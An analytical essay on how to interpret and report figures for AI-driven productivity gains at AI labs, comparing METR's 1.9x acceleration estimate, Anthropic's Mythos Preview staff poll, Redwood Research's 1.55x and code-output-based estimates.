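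METR accepts part of this argument, since it says other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The argument doesn't explain METR's claim about October 2026 as well, because a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would produce one bend followed by a straight line, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. Anthropic also released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the argument requires that the company expanded this kind of training only later. Outsiders can't check the timing because Anthropic keeps such details private.

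If delayed reinforcement learning caused the break, Anthropic's slope should stay roughly constant and OpenAI should not speed up a second time. If AI assistance caused it, both companies should keep accelerating as their agents improve, because OpenAI's researchers rely on agents too. The public index had shown no second break at the frontier by early November, but public models lag behind internal ones by months.

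Attribution by exclusion can also understate AI's effect. It compares today's pace with the old pace, which assumes the old pace would have continued without AI. But diminishing returns, which METR mentions in the summary that uncutnews.ch translated, could have slowed the company down. If Anthropic's slope would have fallen from 15 points a year to 12 without AI, and AI raised it to 29, then AI would have multiplied the pace by 2.4.

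### Levels of assistance and rates of progress

People often confuse how much AI helps researchers at a given time, which is a level, with how much faster progress has become since an earlier date, which compares two rates. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 measured a level, the value of a better model to someone doing one task. METR's 1.9x figure for Anthropic compares the company's pace in two periods.

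If a laboratory's AI tools doubled its pace of progress in 2023 and have not improved since, its index will have risen at the same rate from 2024 to 2026, and comparing those years gives a multiplier of 1x. The laboratory would progress half as fast without the tools, but the comparison doesn't measure that because the tools were in use throughout.

Anthropic's staff already had AI tools before October 2025. If those tools made progress 1.1 times as fast, and AI has since multiplied the pace by a further 1.7, progress is now about 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. This matches METR's measured acceleration only by coincidence, because METR's figure includes causes other than AI and excludes the help that staff had before the break.

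The word "acceleration" adds to the confusion because it can mean either that the pace is faster than before or that it is still rising. A 1.9x slope since October 2025 is an average over about a year. It fits a pace that nearly doubled at once and stayed there, but it also fits a pace of 1.5x for nine months followed by 3x for three. A company in the second situation is moving much faster today than the average suggests, and its next year is likely to look very different. More scores would help to tell the two apart, but so far METR has scores for only a handful of models from the most recent months.

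## Checking a published uplift figure

A reader can check a published uplift figure by answering seven questions in order. Suppose a company announces that AI has made its engineers "4x as productive". For each question, the table gives one possible answer and what the 4x would then amount to.

| Question | A possible answer | What the 4x amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A ratio of what? | Headcount, with λ at 0.5 | 2x in working speed |
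| 2. Against which baseline? | Engineers who have just lost AI, and now take 25% longer by hand than they did in 2021 | 3.2x compared with 2021 |
| 3. On which tasks? | The tasks people choose now that they have AI, with half of the day still going to work that AI doesn't help | 2.6x in value |
| 4. Averaged how? | The plain mean of nine answers of 2x and one of 22x | 2x for the median engineer |
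| 5. At which level? | Coding alone, which takes half of each engineer's time | 2x for the whole job |
| 6. Self-reported, timed or inferred? | Self-reported, by people who overestimate as much as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial | 2.7x |
| 7. Labor alone, or labor with compute? | Labor alone | 1.75x in the overall pace of AI progress |

Each row adjusts the original 4x separately, and some rows are alternative interpretations of the same claim, so they shouldn't be combined. For example, if the 4x describes coding alone, the fifth row already accounts for the half of the day when AI doesn't help, and applying the third row as well would count it twice. Other corrections can be combined. If the engineers meant headcount and also overestimated as much as METR's developers did, their 4x would be 2.7x in headcount, equivalent to 1.64x in working speed, and AI progress would be about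 21% faster.

Some answers raise the figure. If the 4x already describes working speed, it has the same effect as 16 times the headcount at the same λ. If the figure comes from a trial where people withheld tasks they hated doing by hand, as in METR's late-2025 trial, the true speedup is probably larger. When the publisher leaves a question open, the reader can calculate the result under each plausible answer and treat the figure as a range.

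### The Mythos Preview staff survey

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) contains a widely discussed uplift figure. Anthropic surveyed technical staff on how much more productive the model made them "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". Anthropic says it takes this result seriously and that the result matches the company's own experience of the model.

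That part of the card doesn't give the question's wording or the number of respondents. METR describes the survey as a 130-person Slack poll, and Kwa dates it to March 2026.

The first of the seven questions is the hardest to answer. "Productivity uplift" could mean time per task, output per week or value. Anthropic goes on to warn about "productivity uplift on individual tasks", which suggests speed on tasks, while Kwa describes the same result as a gain in output. Anthropic had been more precise in its 2025 staff questionnaire, which offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". That can only mean output per hour, an uplift of 1.2x to 1.4x.

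The card is clearer about the baseline, which is "zero AI assistance", so the 4x includes everything staff already gained from earlier Claude models. If those models had made them twice as productive, Mythos Preview added another 2x. The card still doesn't specify whether staff should imagine losing AI tomorrow or never having had it.

Anthropic later specified that its poll covered projects staff would have worked on regardless of AI. Those are old tasks, so the poll should give a lower figure than one about current work. But METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think of their present tasks, including low-value ones they do only because AI made them easy. Someone quickly answering a Slack poll may well think of last week's work, however the question was worded.

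If the answers followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two thirds of them between 2x and 8x, the geometric mean of 4x would correspond to an arithmetic mean of about 5x. The average counts each person equally, so it describes individuals, and Anthropic does not present it as the speedup of the whole company.

The answers are self-reports about a new tool. An early version of Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February, so in March staff had used it for five weeks at most. In those first weeks, some staff claimed that the model had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims,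 so it would have missed any contributions that staff underrated. Still, the poll took place in roughly the same weeks, and nobody could follow up its answers in the same way.

On the last question, Anthropic states that the 4x covers labor alone. It explains that promising ideas also need testing at scale, which takes compute. It estimates that the observed uplift makes AI progress less than twice as fast. Anthropic gives the 4x in the card as part of an argument that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, so quoting it as evidence of a fourfold acceleration reverses Anthropic's point.

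The card also describes a separate survey of 18 people about what the model could do. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as it did for Opus 4.6. The 4x productivity figure came from a different survey with many more respondents.

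### Greenblatt's 1.55x

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt answers the same question with an estimate of about 1.55x. The figure is a serial labor multiplier, so it covers everything employees do, including meetings. He guesses about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He describes the estimate as low-confidence and imprecise, and thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

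The poll has many respondents but a loosely defined quantity. Greenblatt defines the quantity exactly, but his number is one outsider's judgment, and he publishes no calculation that others could check.

Todd also thinks the poll result is too high and uses a figure of about 1.6x, though he relies partly on Greenblatt. His own argument is based on METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 completes 14-hour tasks half of the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Those tasks are better defined than most research, so Todd thinks researchers could automate less than half of their work and would become less than twice as productive. He makes an exception for researchers who can switch to projects that use huge amounts of basic engineering, and the rise in Anthropic's code output suggests that some did.

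In a February 2026 podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. This gives some support to Greenblatt's 1.55x, which corresponds to overall progress about 18% faster. The match may be partly coincidence, since Amodei did not define his figure and was speaking before Mythos Preview was in wide internal use.

### Five figures for one company

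The table sets out the best-known 2026 figures for Anthropic. The last column converts each one to working speed (the serial labor multiplier).

| Figure | Date | What it measures | Baseline | As working speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x (Anthropic) | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged per contributor per day | The company's average for 2021 to 2024 | 2.3x to 2.9x by Kwa's method |
| 4x (Anthropic) | March 2026 | Staff's own estimates of their productivity | No AI assistance | 4x, 2.6x or 2x, depending on what staff meant |
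| 2.3x to 2.9x (Kwa) | Second quarter of 2026 | Researchers' output, inferred from the 8x | Researchers in 2021 to 2024 | 2.3x to 2.9x |
| 1.55x (Redwood Research) | Spring 2026 | Working speed across the company | No AI, or only the AI of 2020 | 1.55x |
| 1.9x (METR) | October 2026 | Growth of model scores on Anthropic's capability index | The company's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 3.7x, if AI caused about 80% of the acceleration |

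The 8x figure has an unusually firm baseline. Merged code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, so comparing with 2024 or with the four-year average gives the same result. Kwa derived his range from the 8x figure, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

The survey and the code count agree if we assume that researchers spend half their time on code, as they did before AI, and that AI speeds up only that half. With eight times as much code, their present work would take 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8, or 4.5, times as long without AI. In the first quarter, when the survey took place, code output was 5.8 times its old level, which gives 3.4x. Staff who thought accurately about their present tasks would therefore have answered about 4x, although their output was only 2.4 to 2.8 times its old level.

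The result changes if staff answered about projects they would have done anyway. If half of their time goes to work that AI doesn't help with, those projects could go at most twice as fast. For 4x to be accurate, AI must also have sped up most of the thinking, planning and writing. Otherwise, staff overestimated the speedup or answered a different question from the one Anthropic asked.

Differences in definition explain most of the spread among the spring figures. The published figures range from 1.55x to 8x, about fivefold. Converting them to working speed, and reading the poll as a statement about present tasks, narrows the range to 1.55x to 2.9x, less than twofold.

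METR's 1.9x is easy to confuse with the low end of a range in the Mythos Preview card. Using the same kind of index, Anthropic calculated in April that its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the change to specific advances by human researchers. METR's figure runs to October and includes later models, and METR judged that AI caused most of the change.

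### What remains after conversion

The gap between Greenblatt's 1.55x and Kwa's 2.83x, which assumes constant time shares, depends on how much the extra code is worth and how much of the job was coding. If researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, a 1.55x gain implies that eight times as many lines are worth only 2.4 times as much as the old code. If each line is worth as much as before, the same gain implies that they spent only about a fifth of their time coding. Kwa's allowance for wordier code lowers his estimate to about 2x. Anthropic could narrow the gap further by having engineers review a sample of merged changes and checking how its researchers used to divide their time.

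People tend to overestimate their own gains, but correcting for that would not settle the disagreement between Kwa and Greenblatt, because Kwa's estimate of 2.3x to 2.9x uses no survey answers. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that factor to the poll would lower its 4x to 2.7x, although 16 open-source developers using early-2025 tools are a poor guide to Anthropic's staff a year later.

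The figures also go out of date within months. If researchers spend half their time on code, the growth in code output between late 2025 and spring 2026 raised the implied gain from 1.6x to 2.8x. Kwa notes that a simple exponential fit puts code output above 10 times its old level by the end of June, which implies a gain of about 3.2x. Greenblatt's estimates rise more slowly, from about 1.3x for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.55x for Mythos Preview. Two careful analysts can therefore reach different figures because one used data from a quarter earlier.

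Timing may also explain much of METR's higher figure. A working speed of 3.7x corresponds to about 14 times the old code output. If output had kept growing by 38% a quarter, as it did between the first and second quarters, it would have reached about 11 times the old level in the third quarter and 15 times in the fourth. This extrapolates from two data points, but it shows that the spring and autumn figures need not conflict.

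The exponents remain the largest uncertainty in METR's row of the table, because converting a pace of progress into working speed means inverting Greenblatt's formula. The 3.7x in the table assumes his preferred labor exponent of 0.55. An exponent of 0.7 would give 2.8x and one of 0.3 would give 11x, so METR's measurement fits a wide range of claims about Anthropic's staff, including their own October estimate of around 12x. Measuring the pace of progress can't settle how productive researchers are until the exponent is better known.

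### Reporting an uplift figure

A company can answer all seven questions in a sentence or two. For example:

"In September 2026, 48 of our 60 engineers estimated how long they would have needed without any AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median was 1.8 months, and half of the answers were between 1.3 and 2.5. We have not checked the estimates against timed work, and they describe individual engineers, not how fast our products improve."

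The same approach can repair a bad report. Here is a typical summary of the Anthropic poll: "Claude Mythos Preview makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive." Using only what is public, a writer could put it this way:

In a Slack poll in March 2026, about 130 technical staff at Anthropic estimated how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, compared with working without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The geometric mean was about 4x, with a wide spread. Anthropic estimates that these productivity gains sped up its AI progress by less than a factor of two.

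The longer version still doesn't define "productive", because Anthropic's published description doesn't. Greenblatt wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to say so if they made little effort or don't find the answers very meaningful. He would also like to know what the company itself believes, and what individuals such as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, believe. Ideally, he writes, a third party would run the surveys.

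Outsiders can examine evidence that a company won't publish. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a nonpublic document that included an internal review of its February 2026 risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR criticized the survey cited in the risk report for its small sample, its framing and how finely its questions divided the possible answers. The Mythos Preview poll had many more respondents, but a larger sample doesn't fix the framing.

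METR advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers, to survey enough people, and to define uplift carefully, preferably as the value of a person's work rather than the speed of their tasks.

Greenblatt is most interested in answers from employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are a less representative sample. They are less likely to confuse speed with headcount, but they have probably read the same few forecasts, so their answers could share the same errors. A company could ask these employees and a larger group the same question and publish the results separately. If the informed employees gave a much lower figure, that would suggest that confusion about the question had inflated the larger group's figure.

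METR would also shorten its own survey, because many participants complained of fatigue. It suggests randomly choosing some participants to lose access to AI tools for a month, to make the question about giving up the tools more serious. It would also ask how much employers would pay to keep the tools, and what people would give up to keep other useful tools, such as the internet. If an employee would give up a third of her salary to keep AI, but just as much to keep the internet, her answer does not show that AI triples her output.

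METR hopes to run the same survey inside the major AI companies, which would make the companies' figures comparable for the first time. It also wants to survey the same people again over the years. After March 2027, for example, it could compare the gains people report for that month with the median forecast of 2.5x.
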